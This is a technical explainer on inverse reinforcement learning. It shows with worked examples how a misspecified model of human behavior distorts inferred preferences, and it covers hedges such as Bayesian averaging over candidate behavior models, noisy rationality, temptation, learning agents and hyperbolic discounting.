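# Hedging reward inference across several candidate models of human behavior

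## Why one model of human behavior is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The largest published application they know of is at Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

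A false reward function does no harm when the goal is only to copy a skilled driver, provided it produces good driving. But the reward function itself has to be right if the goal is to learn what a person wants so that a machine can pursue it in situations nobody has demonstrated. Skalse and Abate (2024) draw this distinction in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and the problem they describe mostly affects attempts to learn what people want.

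Inferring what people want from their behavior requires a behavior model, which is an assumption about how wants turn into actions. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Hedged reward inference is a collection of methods for drawing conclusions about what people want without relying entirely on one behavior model.

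### From rewards to behavior and back

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward function R assigns a number to each state and action, expressing how much the agent values that combination. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards under a given R. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers R from the behavior of a demonstrator, the person or agent being observed.

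Inferring a reward function from behavior requires a behavior model, which Skalse and Abate define as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. In the oldest such model, the demonstrator always takes the best action. This is too strict for people, because a single mistake has probability zero under the true reward function and so permanently rules that function out.

The usual repair is the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

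P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Here Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the demonstrator can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over all available actions a′, so that the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator picks the best action more often. Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit. In their interpretation, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option, but the observer cannot see everything that makes it best.

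Much of machine learning still uses this model of human behavior by default. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes it as the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of model outputs. They normally use one fixed β for all the feedback, regardless of the question or who answers it.

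Even a correct behavior model seldom singles out one reward function. Suppose an agent keeps taking an action that leads to three different states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any of the three would explain the habit. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a case like this to argue for a probability distribution over reward functions in place of a single answer. Bayes' theorem supplies it:

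P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

The prior P(R) is the probability of each reward function before any observation. Multiplying it by the probabilities of the k observed choices under that reward function, then rescaling the results to add up to one, gives the posterior. This multiplication assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same throughout. Someone who is still learning the task violates that assumption, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) starts from this case.

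The posterior expresses uncertainty about R, but every factor after the prior comes from the behavior model, and no term in the formula represents the chance that this model is false. A wrong model can therefore produce a narrow posterior around the wrong R, rather than a wide one.

### The snack example

This can happen even in a very small case. A person picks a snack or a salad at each meal. Let d be the reward of the snack minus the reward of the salad, and suppose d is either +1 (the person prefers the snack) or −1 (the person prefers the salad), with equal prior probability. The person picks the snack at seven of ten meals.

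Model A is the noisily rational model. With two options and β = 1, the formula above reduces to P(snack) = σ(d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function. Model B describes a tempted person, with P(snack) = σ(d + 2). The extra 2 represents the pull of a snack within arm's reach, which affects what the person picks but isn't part of what they value.

| Behavior model | d | P(snack) at each meal | Probability of the ten choices, in order | Posterior probability of d |
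| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (noisily rational) | +1 | 0.731 | 0.00217 | 98.2% |
| A (noisily rational) | −1 | 0.269 | 0.0000398 | 1.8% |
| B (tempted) | +1 | 0.953 | 0.0000759 | 3.4% |
| B (tempted) | −1 | 0.731 | 0.00217 | 96.6% |

The fourth column is P(snack) to the seventh power times P(salad) to the third. Under A, each snack multiplies the odds in favor of d = +1 by 0.731/0.269, which is e, and each salad divides them by e. Seven snacks and three salads therefore give odds of e⁴, or about 55 to 1, which is a 98.2% probability of "prefers the snack". Under B, a snack is weak evidence because a tempted person would often take it whichever food they preferred, while a salad is strong evidence of wanting salad. The three salads outweigh the seven snacks, giving odds of about 29 to 1, or a 96.6% probability of "prefers the salad".

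The two models differ only in a constant inside a formula, yet the same ten meals lead them to opposite conclusions, each with more than 95% confidence. They also disagree at six and at eight snacks out of ten, because under B the evidence favors the snack only if a person takes it at more than about 87% of meals.

More data would not help someone who had settled on the wrong model. With 70 snacks in 100 meals, the odds for the snack under A become e⁴⁰ to 1, and those for the salad under B become about e³³·⁵ to 1. Checking how well the model fits would not help either. The favored explanations, A with d = +1 and B with d = −1, both put the chance of a snack at 0.731, so they predict the meals equally well. In other cases, a bad fit can reveal a wrong model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) constructs a simple driving scenario where IRL cannot reproduce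 the behavior of a driver with limited attention, even after fitting extra rewards, the amount of randomness and the discount rate.

An early example comes from a paper by Evans and colleagues. Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store on the way, and eats there instead. Neither preference explains this as a plan, because if she preferred the cafe she would have eaten there, and if she preferred donuts she would have gone to another branch of the store that was closer to where she started. Her behavior does fit hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward gains disproportionately in value as it gets closer, provided she fails to foresee the effect. In a variant with three outings, the agent eats donuts twice and at the cafe once. Someone using a model without this kind of inconsistency would infer that the agent prefers donuts and treat the cafe visit as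 noise. Evans and colleagues stress that human departures from optimal choice are systematic in this way, and noise is a poor description of errors that always go in the same direction. The 2021 paper *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* found in simulations that wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

### How far a small error can reach

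Models A and B differ a good deal, so the snack example leaves open whether a nearly correct behavior model would give a nearly correct reward function. Skalse and Abate study this question mathematically. In their framework, the demonstrator has a true reward function R* and behaves according to some model g, which produces the policy g(R*). The algorithm assumes a different model f and, given unlimited data, returns a reward function R_h that satisfies f(R_h) = g(R*). In the snack example, if d could be any number, an algorithm that assumed model A and observed a tempted person with d = −1 would solve σ(d_h) = σ(−1 + 2) and return d_h = +1.

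Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when the inferred reward function is equivalent to the true one. Inference that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any error in that assumption. The noisily rational model is more robust and leads to the right optimal policies whenever the demonstrator takes every action with some probability and the best action with the highest probability. This condition is broad, but a person who prefers salad and yet mostly eats snacks out of temptation violates it.

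A stricter standard is that the inferred reward function should rank all policies correctly, which matters when a machine cannot find the best policy and has to compare imperfect ones. By this standard, a wrong β is the only harmless error in the noisily rational model. In the snack example, changing β in model A changes the confidence in the conclusion but not the conclusion itself. The odds are e^(4β), so the probability for the snack is 88.1% at β = 0.5 and 99.97% at β = 2.

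The 2023 analysis can only classify reward functions as equivalent or not equivalent. The 2024 paper measures how far apart they are, on a scale where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways, and 0.5 is typical of two unrelated reward functions. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavior model, including the noisily rational one, can guarantee an error bound below 1 on this scale if the demonstrator's policy may differ from the model even slightly. The snack example shows part of the reason. If d can be as small as 0.01 in either direction, the chance of a snack is 0.5025 or 0.4975, so a change of only 0.005 in that chance makes one preference look like its opposite.

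Their result on discounting is more surprising. An algorithm that assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the demonstrator's cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. An example with three states shows why. An agent can go from the start straight to the end or stop at a midpoint on the way. Any reward function for these states can be changed by adding 900 to the reward for reaching the midpoint and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the next step. For a demonstrator with γ = 0.90, the changes cancel exactly, since 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so its behavior cannot reveal which reward function is the true one. At γ = 0.89, the changes make the detour worth 10 more. Scaling up both changes increases this discrepancy until it outweighs everything else in the reward function. An algorithm that assumes 0.89 has to return the same answer for both reward functions, and that answer will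 be badly wrong for at least one of them.

Errors about the transition function have the same effect. Two reward functions can both favor going right on a slippery floor, where a step to the right may drift diagonally, but favor opposite directions on a floor with good grip. Neither kind of error is unusual. Published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, so an assumed γ will rarely be exact.

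These theorems may overstate the practical risk, because they cover the worst case, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to void the guarantee. A hidden payment of 900 followed by a charge of 1,000 is a strange thing for a person to care about. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that ruling out such reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees, provided that the true reward function is not ruled out too. The snack example is a reason not to rely too heavily on this, because the inference goes wrong even with just two ordinary reward functions, although it takes a large error in the behavior model.

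*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. If a demonstrator's choices are partly random, assuming the wrong noise level only multiplies the inferred reward function by a constant. More generally, if some reward function close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behavior, the inferred reward function carries over to new environments about as well as that behavior warrants, apart from sampling error. This covers a person who is slightly mistaken about the goal, but not a tempted person, because the reward difference that explains a tempted person's meals is d + 2, which has the wrong sign for someone who prefers salad.

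Any model used to infer rewards from human behavior will be wrong somewhere, and the person using it usually won't know where. Researchers have improved these models by including hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk, and by learning the model from data, all of which can reduce the error. But no one is close to a complete account of how preferences produce behavior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that such an account would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology.

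### Three hedges

There are three main ways to avoid relying on a single model. The first is to average over models by listing candidates, such as A and B, and weighting the conclusions from each by how probable that model is given the data. The second is to guard against the worst case by choosing whatever does best against the least favorable of the possible demonstrators, without assigning them probabilities. The third is to act cautiously, leaving the reward function uncertain and looking for actions that turn out tolerably under every version of it that is still plausible. These methods can be combined, since averaging over models usually leaves some uncertainty for a cautious planner to handle. Someone stocking a kitchen for the person in the example would buy only snacks if they relied on model A and only salad if they relied on model B, while a cautious buyer who trusted neither would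 buy some of each.

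## Choosing the candidate models

Averaging over models of human behavior requires a list of candidates, and the choice of candidates limits what the inference can conclude. Bayes' theorem shifts probability toward the models that predict the data best, but a model left off the list has a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise.

An observer can't avoid choosing candidates by listing every conceivable model. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) gives a framework that shows why. It describes a demonstrator as a planner, a function that takes an environment and a set of parameters and returns behavior. The parameters cover everything subjective about the person, including the reward function, the discount factor, beliefs about the environment and any biases. The observer fixes some of these in advance and infers the rest from behavior. In ordinary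 IRL, the observer fixes everything except the reward function. If the observer fixes nothing, they can't learn anything useful, because any reward function can produce the observed behavior under some planner.

In the snack example, the observer fixes the pull of temptation at 0 in model A and at 2 in model B, then infers d under each. The observer could instead ask the person which food they prefer and use the meals to estimate the pull of temptation. Jarrett and colleagues similarly specified the value of a confident diagnosis and the cost of a brain scan, then used records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease to estimate how optimistically clinicians interpreted the evidence. The clinicians' interpretations appeared much less optimistic when the patient was over 75.

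### Five families of behavior model

The smallest extension of the noisily rational model is to treat β as unknown and infer it along with the reward function. If β is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2 in the snack example, the probability that the person prefers the snack is 94%. Like the choice of a fixed β, inferring β affects only the confidence in the conclusion.

People also choose more carefully in some situations than in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the single β with a function β(s) of the state:

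P(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, r(s) is the reward in each state, and the sum runs over the states in the trajectory. Letting β vary can reverse a conclusion, which a constant β can't do. Suppose that six of the seven snacks came late at night, when the person hardly thinks about food and β is 0.1. At the other four meals β is 1, and the person ate one snack and three salads. The late snacks then count for little as evidence, and the ten meals imply an 80% probability that the person prefers the salad.

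Other demonstrators plan only a few steps ahead. A model for them replaces Q*(s, a) in the noisily rational formula with Q_h(s, a), the most reward the person can expect within h steps:

Q_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q_{h−1}(s′, a′)], with Q_0 = 0

Suppose a snack gives a reward of 1 now and −2 at the next step, a salad gives 0, and γ = 0.9. Someone who looks two steps ahead values the snack at 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 and usually leaves it, while someone who looks only one step ahead (h = 1) values it at 1 and usually takes it. An observer who assumes full foresight would conclude that the second person doesn't mind the later penalty.

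Attitudes to risk can mislead an observer in a similar way. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, a person values a gamble at Σ w(p) v(x), summed over its possible outcomes x and their probabilities p. The function v measures gains and losses from a reference point and gives losses more weight. The function w distorts probabilities, and a common choice for it is

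w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

At c = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5%. An observer who assumes the person weighs it at 1% can explain why they bought a lottery ticket only by concluding that the prize is worth more than five times as much to them as it really is.

The fifth family covers demonstrators who are still learning. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, model the learner with two functions. One turns the person's current estimates of how good each action is into a policy, and the other updates those estimates after each attempt at the task. To test a candidate reward function, the observer calculates the rewards the person would have received so far, runs the updates, and finds the probability of the next attempt under the resulting policy.

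Watching someone learn can reveal more about their preferences than watching an expert. In one of Giles and Chan's examples, one action usually yields an apple and another usually yields a banana. If the link weakens until each action is equally likely to yield either fruit, an expert has no reason to favor either action, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A learner who doesn't know this tends to repeat an action after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other one, which reveals their preference.

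How much a learner's behavior reveals about their rewards depends on how they learn. A no-regret learner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks toward zero over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that an observer of such a learner can identify the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. The observer can do this simply by predicting that whatever the learner last did in that state is best. With a single state and rewards between 0 and 1, the total loss from this rule is at most 1 more than the bound on the learner's own loss. But someone who always takes the first action is a no-regret learner whether only that action has any value or all the actions are equally good. The observer can't tell these cases apart, and so wouldn't know what to offer if, for example, the person's favorite food ran out.

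A learner who becomes noisily rational reveals more about the rewards, because they keep taking worse actions at rates that reflect how much worse those actions are. An observer who knows β can estimate each action's reward, up to a shared constant, by taking the logarithm of how often the learner chooses it and dividing by β. The average error shrinks toward zero with more observations, provided that the learner tries every action.

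Hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs about the environment are also common candidates, and researchers have already inferred both jointly with rewards.

### Three forms of list

The simplest list contains a few named biases, such as models A and B, with a prior probability for each. The result is easy to interpret, because a high posterior for model B means the person is probably tempted. But the 2 in model B is arbitrary, and the real pull of the snack could easily be 0.7 or 3.

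A continuous family avoids this by making the size of the bias a parameter to infer. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, build one for groups of people who share a goal but differ in skill. Their method, IRLEED, gives each demonstrator i a reward bias εᵢ and a precision βᵢ:

Pᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Q(s, a; r + εᵢ))

Here r is the shared reward function, and Q(s, a; r + εᵢ) is the value of action a in state s to someone who pursues r + εᵢ. The tempted person in the snack example has a bias of +2 toward the snack. The algorithm alternates between working out each person's policy and adjusting r, εᵢ and βᵢ to make the data more likely. People with higher precision have more influence on r.

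In a simulated grid world with five flawed demonstrators, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard IRL. Beliaev and Pedarsani also combined simulated expert play of two Atari games with recordings of skilled human players. The recordings differed from the simulated play in color and timing. With this mixed data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than the IRL method it extends. Only the grid-world experiments examined whether the inferred reward function was right.

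Each demonstrator's behavior depends only on the sum r + εᵢ, so the algorithm could set r to zero and explain everyone through their biases without lowering the likelihood. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore add a penalty for large biases, which makes r reflect what the demonstrators have in common. For example, suppose three equally precise people all prefer salad (d = −1), but one of them is tempted. Their behavior corresponds to differences of +1, −1 and −1. Minimizing the total squared size of the biases sets the shared difference to the average, −1/3, which has the right sign. If all three are tempted, their behavior corresponds to differences of +1, and the method gives the wrong result that they prefer snacks. The grid-world test didn't cover this case because its biases were drawn at random around zero and tended to cancel out across demonstrators.

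Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, don't name any biases. Instead they assign a probability density to every possible policy:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward of the policy π, so better policies are more likely. The person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps it. Under the ordinary noisily rational model, each choice is a fresh draw, and past mistakes don't help to predict future ones once the reward function is known. If someone has taken a slightly longer route to work for four days, the noisily rational model still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day, while the Boltzmann policy distribution predicts the longer one again.

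No computer can list every policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn random numbers into policies, with an objective that favored high reward and variety. A second network learned from thousands of simulated episodes to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones. They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Even with the correct reward function, the noisily rational model predicted people's actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens. The Boltzmann policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained on human games, although its only human data came from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes.

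Laidlaw and Dragan expect the better model to improve reward inference too, but they left that to later work. The snack example suggests that the better model would make the observer much less confident. A policy here is the probability of taking the snack at each meal. Let β = 1, let J be the average reward per meal, and suppose all probabilities would be equally likely without the effect of J. Seven snacks in ten meals then give only a 58% probability that the person prefers the snack. More meals in the same proportion cannot raise this above 60%, because they are mostly evidence of a habit, which could be a bad one. A higher β would raise this limit but not remove it.

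### Which models belong on the list

A model belongs on the list if there is evidence that people behave as it describes, the observer can compute its likelihood, and including it could change the inferred reward function.

Evidence about how people behave matters because the observed choices alone can't rule out every strange model. One such model describes a person who tends to choose whatever they like less, with P(snack) = σ(−d). It fits the ten meals exactly as well as model A and implies the opposite preference. An observer who gave the two models equal weight would stay at 50% on which option the person prefers, whatever the person ate. Only outside knowledge that people seldom behave like this justifies leaving the model out.

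To have a likelihood, a model must give a probability for the observed actions under each candidate reward function. To turn "people snack more under stress" into a candidate, someone must specify how much more, and how the observer would know about the stress. Computing the likelihood takes one line of arithmetic for models A and B. A model of a learner requires simulating the person's whole learning history for every reward function, and the Boltzmann policy distribution requires neural networks even when the reward function is known.

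The last criterion excludes models that add work without affecting the answer, as varying β does in the snack example. The behavior model does matter in a simulation by Jarrett and colleagues, where doctors can keep testing a patient or announce a diagnosis. Each test has a reward of −1, and a diagnosis has a reward of 10 if right and −36 if wrong. One doctor overreacts to test results, while another reads them correctly but makes a diagnosis with too little certainty. Both tend to diagnose the disease after two positive tests, when an unbiased doctor would wait for a third.

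Standard IRL assumes that the doctors are unbiased, so it attributes their haste to the reward function. For both doctors, a wrong diagnosis is actually 3.6 times as bad as a right one is good, but standard IRL infers a ratio of 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second. An observer would conclude that both doctors care too little about mistakes. Given the true penalties, a model with a separate parameter for each bias could distinguish the two doctors.

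### Prior weights from experimental economics

Economists have measured how common some of these ways of choosing are, which can help an observer set prior weights. For *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, Harrison and Rutström (2008) gave 158 people at the University of Central Florida 60 pairs of lotteries each and paid them according to some of their choices. Some participants could only win money, while others received money at the start and could lose it. Excluding the 1.7% of cases where people said they were indifferent, the experiment produced 9,311 choices.

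Researchers usually use such data to decide which theory wins. Harrison and Rutström instead allowed each choice to come either from expected utility theory, in which people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, or from prospect theory:

P(choice) = m × P(choice | expected utility) + (1 − m) × P(choice | prospect theory)

Harrison and Rutström estimated the share m together with the parameters of both theories, using a finite mixture model. They found substantial weight on both theories and concluded that each is correct for a different part of the sample or of the decisions.

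*Choice Under Uncertainty in Developing Countries* (Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor, 2005) reports an earlier experiment with the same method, in which 531 people in poor areas of Ethiopia, India and Uganda each made eight choices between lotteries. Just over 50% behaved in line with expected utility theory and the rest in line with prospect theory. The inferred risk preferences depended on whether the researchers fitted the theories separately or together. People appeared risk-averse when either theory was fitted alone to everyone, but when both were fitted together, only the expected utility group did, and the prospect theory group appeared risk-seeking.

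These shares are a reasonable starting point for a model of gambling, but they are weak evidence about meals or driving. An observer also has to check whether a share is of choices or of people. Harrison and Rutström estimate a share of choices. If a person is equally likely to follow model A or model B at each meal, then choosing the snack at 70 of 100 meals gives an 87% probability that they prefer it. But if half of all people follow A at every meal and the other half follow B, the same 70 snacks leave the probability at 50%.

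### Lists that are too short or too permissive

If the list of models leaves out a behavior, the observer attributes that behavior to the reward function, as happened with the hasty doctors. The observer can also learn almost nothing about the reward. Giles and Chan simulated learners in a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer who wrongly assumed that the learners' behavior was stable still gave it a probability close to 4%. The earliest attempts misled this observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

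The list doesn't have to be exact, however. In most of their tests, an observer who knew that the demonstrator was learning did well even with the wrong settings for the learning process. A rough model from the right family can therefore be more useful than a refined one from the wrong family.

A list of candidate models can also be too permissive, so that it explains the same behavior in too many ways. In Lerner's model, behavior depends on the person's reliability β(s) multiplied by the reward r(s). If both functions can take the same form, swapping them doesn't change the product, so you can't tell from one person's data which is which. Lerner proposes observing several people who have the same reward function but different strengths and weaknesses, though so far only a small grid-world test supports this.

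IRLEED relies on the same idea, and in both cases it works only for weaknesses that people don't share. Nearly everyone is tempted by a snack within arm's reach, so adding more people to the data would not expose that temptation. An observer who suspects a common bias like this should include it explicitly in the list and look for evidence of its size elsewhere, for example by comparing what people eat when the snacks are within reach with what they eat when the snacks are in another room.

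## Inferring rewards and behavior models together

An observer with a list of behavior models can treat the choice between them as one more unknown, and infer it from the same data as the reward function. Let M stand for a model on the list. Bayes' theorem gives the joint posterior, which is the probability of each pair of reward function and behavior model after seeing the data:

P(R, M | data) ∝ P(data | R, M) × P(R | M) × P(M)

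P(M) is the prior probability of model M. P(R | M) is the prior over reward functions under that model, and it can differ between models. A model of temptation might need two numbers for a snack, one for the taste and one for how the person feels an hour later, while model A needs only one. P(data | R, M) is the likelihood, the probability of the observed choices if a person with reward function R behaves as M describes.

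Someone who wants to help the person needs to know R, and M matters only as a means to that. Adding up the joint posterior over all the models removes M:

P(R | data) = Σ_M P(R, M | data) = Σ_M P(R | data, M) × P(M | data)

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging because the last expression is an average over models. P(R | data, M) is what an observer would conclude by trusting M completely, and the average weights each conclusion by the posterior probability of its model.

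Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) developed an early version of this approach in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*. They put a prior on reward functions and, for each one, a prior on the policies that a person with that reward function might follow. The posterior probability of a reward function is then proportional to its prior times the probability of the observed actions, averaged over those policies. Ramachandran and Amir had fixed the link between rewards and actions in advance, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis considered the weakest point of the older method.

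In their experiments, the possible policies were all noisily rational, with an unknown β. They simulated demonstrators in random decision problems and in mazes where each move succeeded with probability 0.7, inferred the reward function, and computed the best policy for it. This policy did better than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's true rewards, even when the demonstrator was already close to optimal. Three older methods generally did not outperform the demonstrator. But every demonstrator was noisily rational, so the experiments provide little evidence about hedging between different kinds of behavior.

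### Marginal likelihood and best fit

The weight of each model in the average comes from a second application of Bayes' theorem:

P(M | data) ∝ P(data | M) × P(M), where P(data | M) = Σ_R P(data | R, M) × P(R | M)

P(data | M), the marginal likelihood of the model, is the probability of the data averaged over all the reward functions that the observer considered possible beforehand. It differs from the best fit, which is the probability of the data under the reward function that makes them most likely.

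The difference matters when one model is more flexible than another. Suppose the observer in the snack example adds a model C, which is like the tempted model B except that the pull of the snack is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. All three models have the same best fit to the ten meals, 0.00217, because each allows some combination that puts the chance of a snack at 0.731. Their marginal likelihoods are 0.00111 for A, 0.00112 for B and 0.00069 for C. Most of the combinations C allows predict many more snacks than the person ate, or fewer, which lowers its average. An observer who began with equal weights on the three models would end with about 24% on C.

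So marginal likelihood penalizes flexibility automatically, whereas best fit can only improve as a model gets more parameters. But marginal likelihood also depends on the prior over those parameters. If the observer had let the pull range up to 10 instead of 4, C would have scored worse still for the same person and meals.

### The averaged snack calculation

If A and B are the only models on the list, the seven snacks and three salads have four possible explanations. The table gives the likelihood of each and its posterior probability under two priors over the models. In both cases, d = +1 and d = −1 are equally likely beforehand.

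| Behavior model | d | Likelihood of the ten meals | Posterior, A and B equally likely | Posterior, 80% A and 20% B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (noisily rational) | +1 | 0.00217 | 48.7% | 78.3% |
| A (noisily rational) | −1 | 0.0000398 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| B (tempted) | +1 | 0.0000759 | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| B (tempted) | −1 | 0.00217 | 48.7% | 19.6% |
| **Total for "prefers the snack"** | | | **50.4%** | **79.0%** |

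With equal priors, the two confident and opposite conclusions nearly cancel, and the observer gives "prefers the snack" a probability of 50.4%, almost the same as before the first meal. With an 80% prior on A, that probability is 79.0%. Most of this comes from the prior, since A and B predict these meals about equally well, and the probability of A only moves from 80% to 79.7%.

The joint posterior holds more information than the total in the last row, however. With equal priors, over 97% of the probability is on two explanations: the person likes snacks and isn't tempted, or prefers salad but is tempted. If the observer then learned separately that the person is easily tempted, the probability that the person prefers salad would be 96.6%.

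Averaging lowers the observer's confidence only where the models disagree and the data don't settle which is right. If the person had eaten three snacks and seven salads, both models would favor salad, and averaging them with equal priors would give salad a probability of 98.2%.

The averaged probability matches the actual frequency across many people if the true model is on the list and the priors match the population, though the averaged answer can still be wrong about any one person. For example, if 80% of people behave like A and 20% like B, with preferences evenly split within each group, then 79.0% of the people who produce this record of ten meals prefer the snack. An observer who used only A would give each of them a 98.2% chance of preferring it, and would be wrong about 21% of them while expecting to be wrong about 1.8%.

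### Temptation and false beliefs

In the snack example, temptation is just a constant added inside a formula. Evans and colleagues built a joint inference in which it comes out of how the person plans. They describe a person by five things:

θ = (p(s), R, Y, k, β)

Here p(s) is the person's beliefs about the state of the world (such as whether a shop is open), Y is the type of planner, and k is how steeply the person discounts the future. R and β mean the same as before, though the paper writes them as U and α. The observer starts with a separate uniform prior on each, within limits, and infers all five together from the person's actions.

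Hyperbolic discounting divides a reward that is t steps away by 1 + kt. With k = 1 and steps of one day, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100. This never happens with the ordinary discount factor γ, because each extra day of waiting multiplies the value by γ.

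Discounting alone doesn't determine what a person will do, since a plan also depends on what they expect to choose later. The model handles this with a pair of formulas that refer to each other:

P(a | s, t) ∝ exp(β EU(s, a, t))

EU(s, a, t) = R(s, a) / (1 + kt) + E[EU(s′, a′, t + 1)]

EU is expected utility, and t is how far in the future the person is imagining the action. To find out what the person does now, the observer sets t to 0. The expectation runs over the next state s′ and the next action a′, and the two types of time-inconsistent planner differ only in how they predict a′:

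- A naive planner predicts it with P(a′ | s′, t + 1). They assume that their future self will weigh the options as they do today.
- A sophisticated planner predicts it with P(a′ | s′, 0). They know that when the moment comes, delays will count from that moment.

The type Y can also be a person who doesn't discount at all.

Evans and colleagues apply this to a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store, D1 and D2. Alice, who set off for the cafe but ate donuts at D2, is a naive planner. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, and she takes a longer route to the cafe to avoid D2.

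A made-up example shows how one set of preferences leads to both paths. Suppose k = 1, a donut is worth 10, and a meal at the cafe is worth 24. D1 is four steps from the start and D2 is five. The cafe is seven steps away by the street that passes D2, and nine by the detour.

| Option | Value as seen from the start |
| --- | --- |
| Donut at D1 | 10 / 5 = 2.0 |
| Donut at D2 | 10 / 6 = 1.7 |
| Cafe, passing D2 | 24 / 8 = 3.0 |
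| Cafe, by the detour | 24 / 10 = 2.4 |

Alice picks the option worth 3.0. At the door of D2, the donut is worth its full 10 to her, while the cafe is still two steps away and worth 24 / 3 = 8, so she goes in. Beth foresees that the short route would lead her to a donut at D2, worth 1.7, so her best option is the detour, worth 2.4. Without the detour, she would go to D1.

An observer who sees Alice's path can explain it in two main ways. Either Alice chooses very erratically, or she is naive and values the cafe more than donuts, but not by too much. With the numbers above, the second explanation requires the cafe to be worth between 16 and 30. Below 16 she would have gone to D1 at the start, and above 30 she would have walked past D2.

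False beliefs can also explain a person's behavior. The person begins with beliefs p(s) and updates them by Bayes' theorem after each observation, so they might walk toward a shop, see that it is closed and turn elsewhere. Suppose the noodle shop is closed on the day Beth takes her detour. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The joint posterior captures how inferences about her preferences depend on her beliefs. Her path is good evidence that she likes noodles if she was sure the shop was open, but no evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

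For the three outings that end in donuts twice and at the cafe once, the joint inference gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. The cafe outing is the same as Beth's, which takes the long way around D2. Someone who simply liked donuts better would have had little reason to walk that far, but a person prone to temptation could easily have had donuts on the other two outings. The remaining doubt comes partly from the possibility that the person chooses very erratically. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of such behavior, the probability that the person prefers the cafe rose above 0.59.

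### Comparing the inference with human judges

Alice and Beth are invented, so there is no record of what they want. Evans and colleagues therefore compared their results with the judgments of people who saw the same paths, assuming that people are good at working out what others want in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's path after two earlier outings that suggested she liked the cafe. They then rated several explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or a longer walk.

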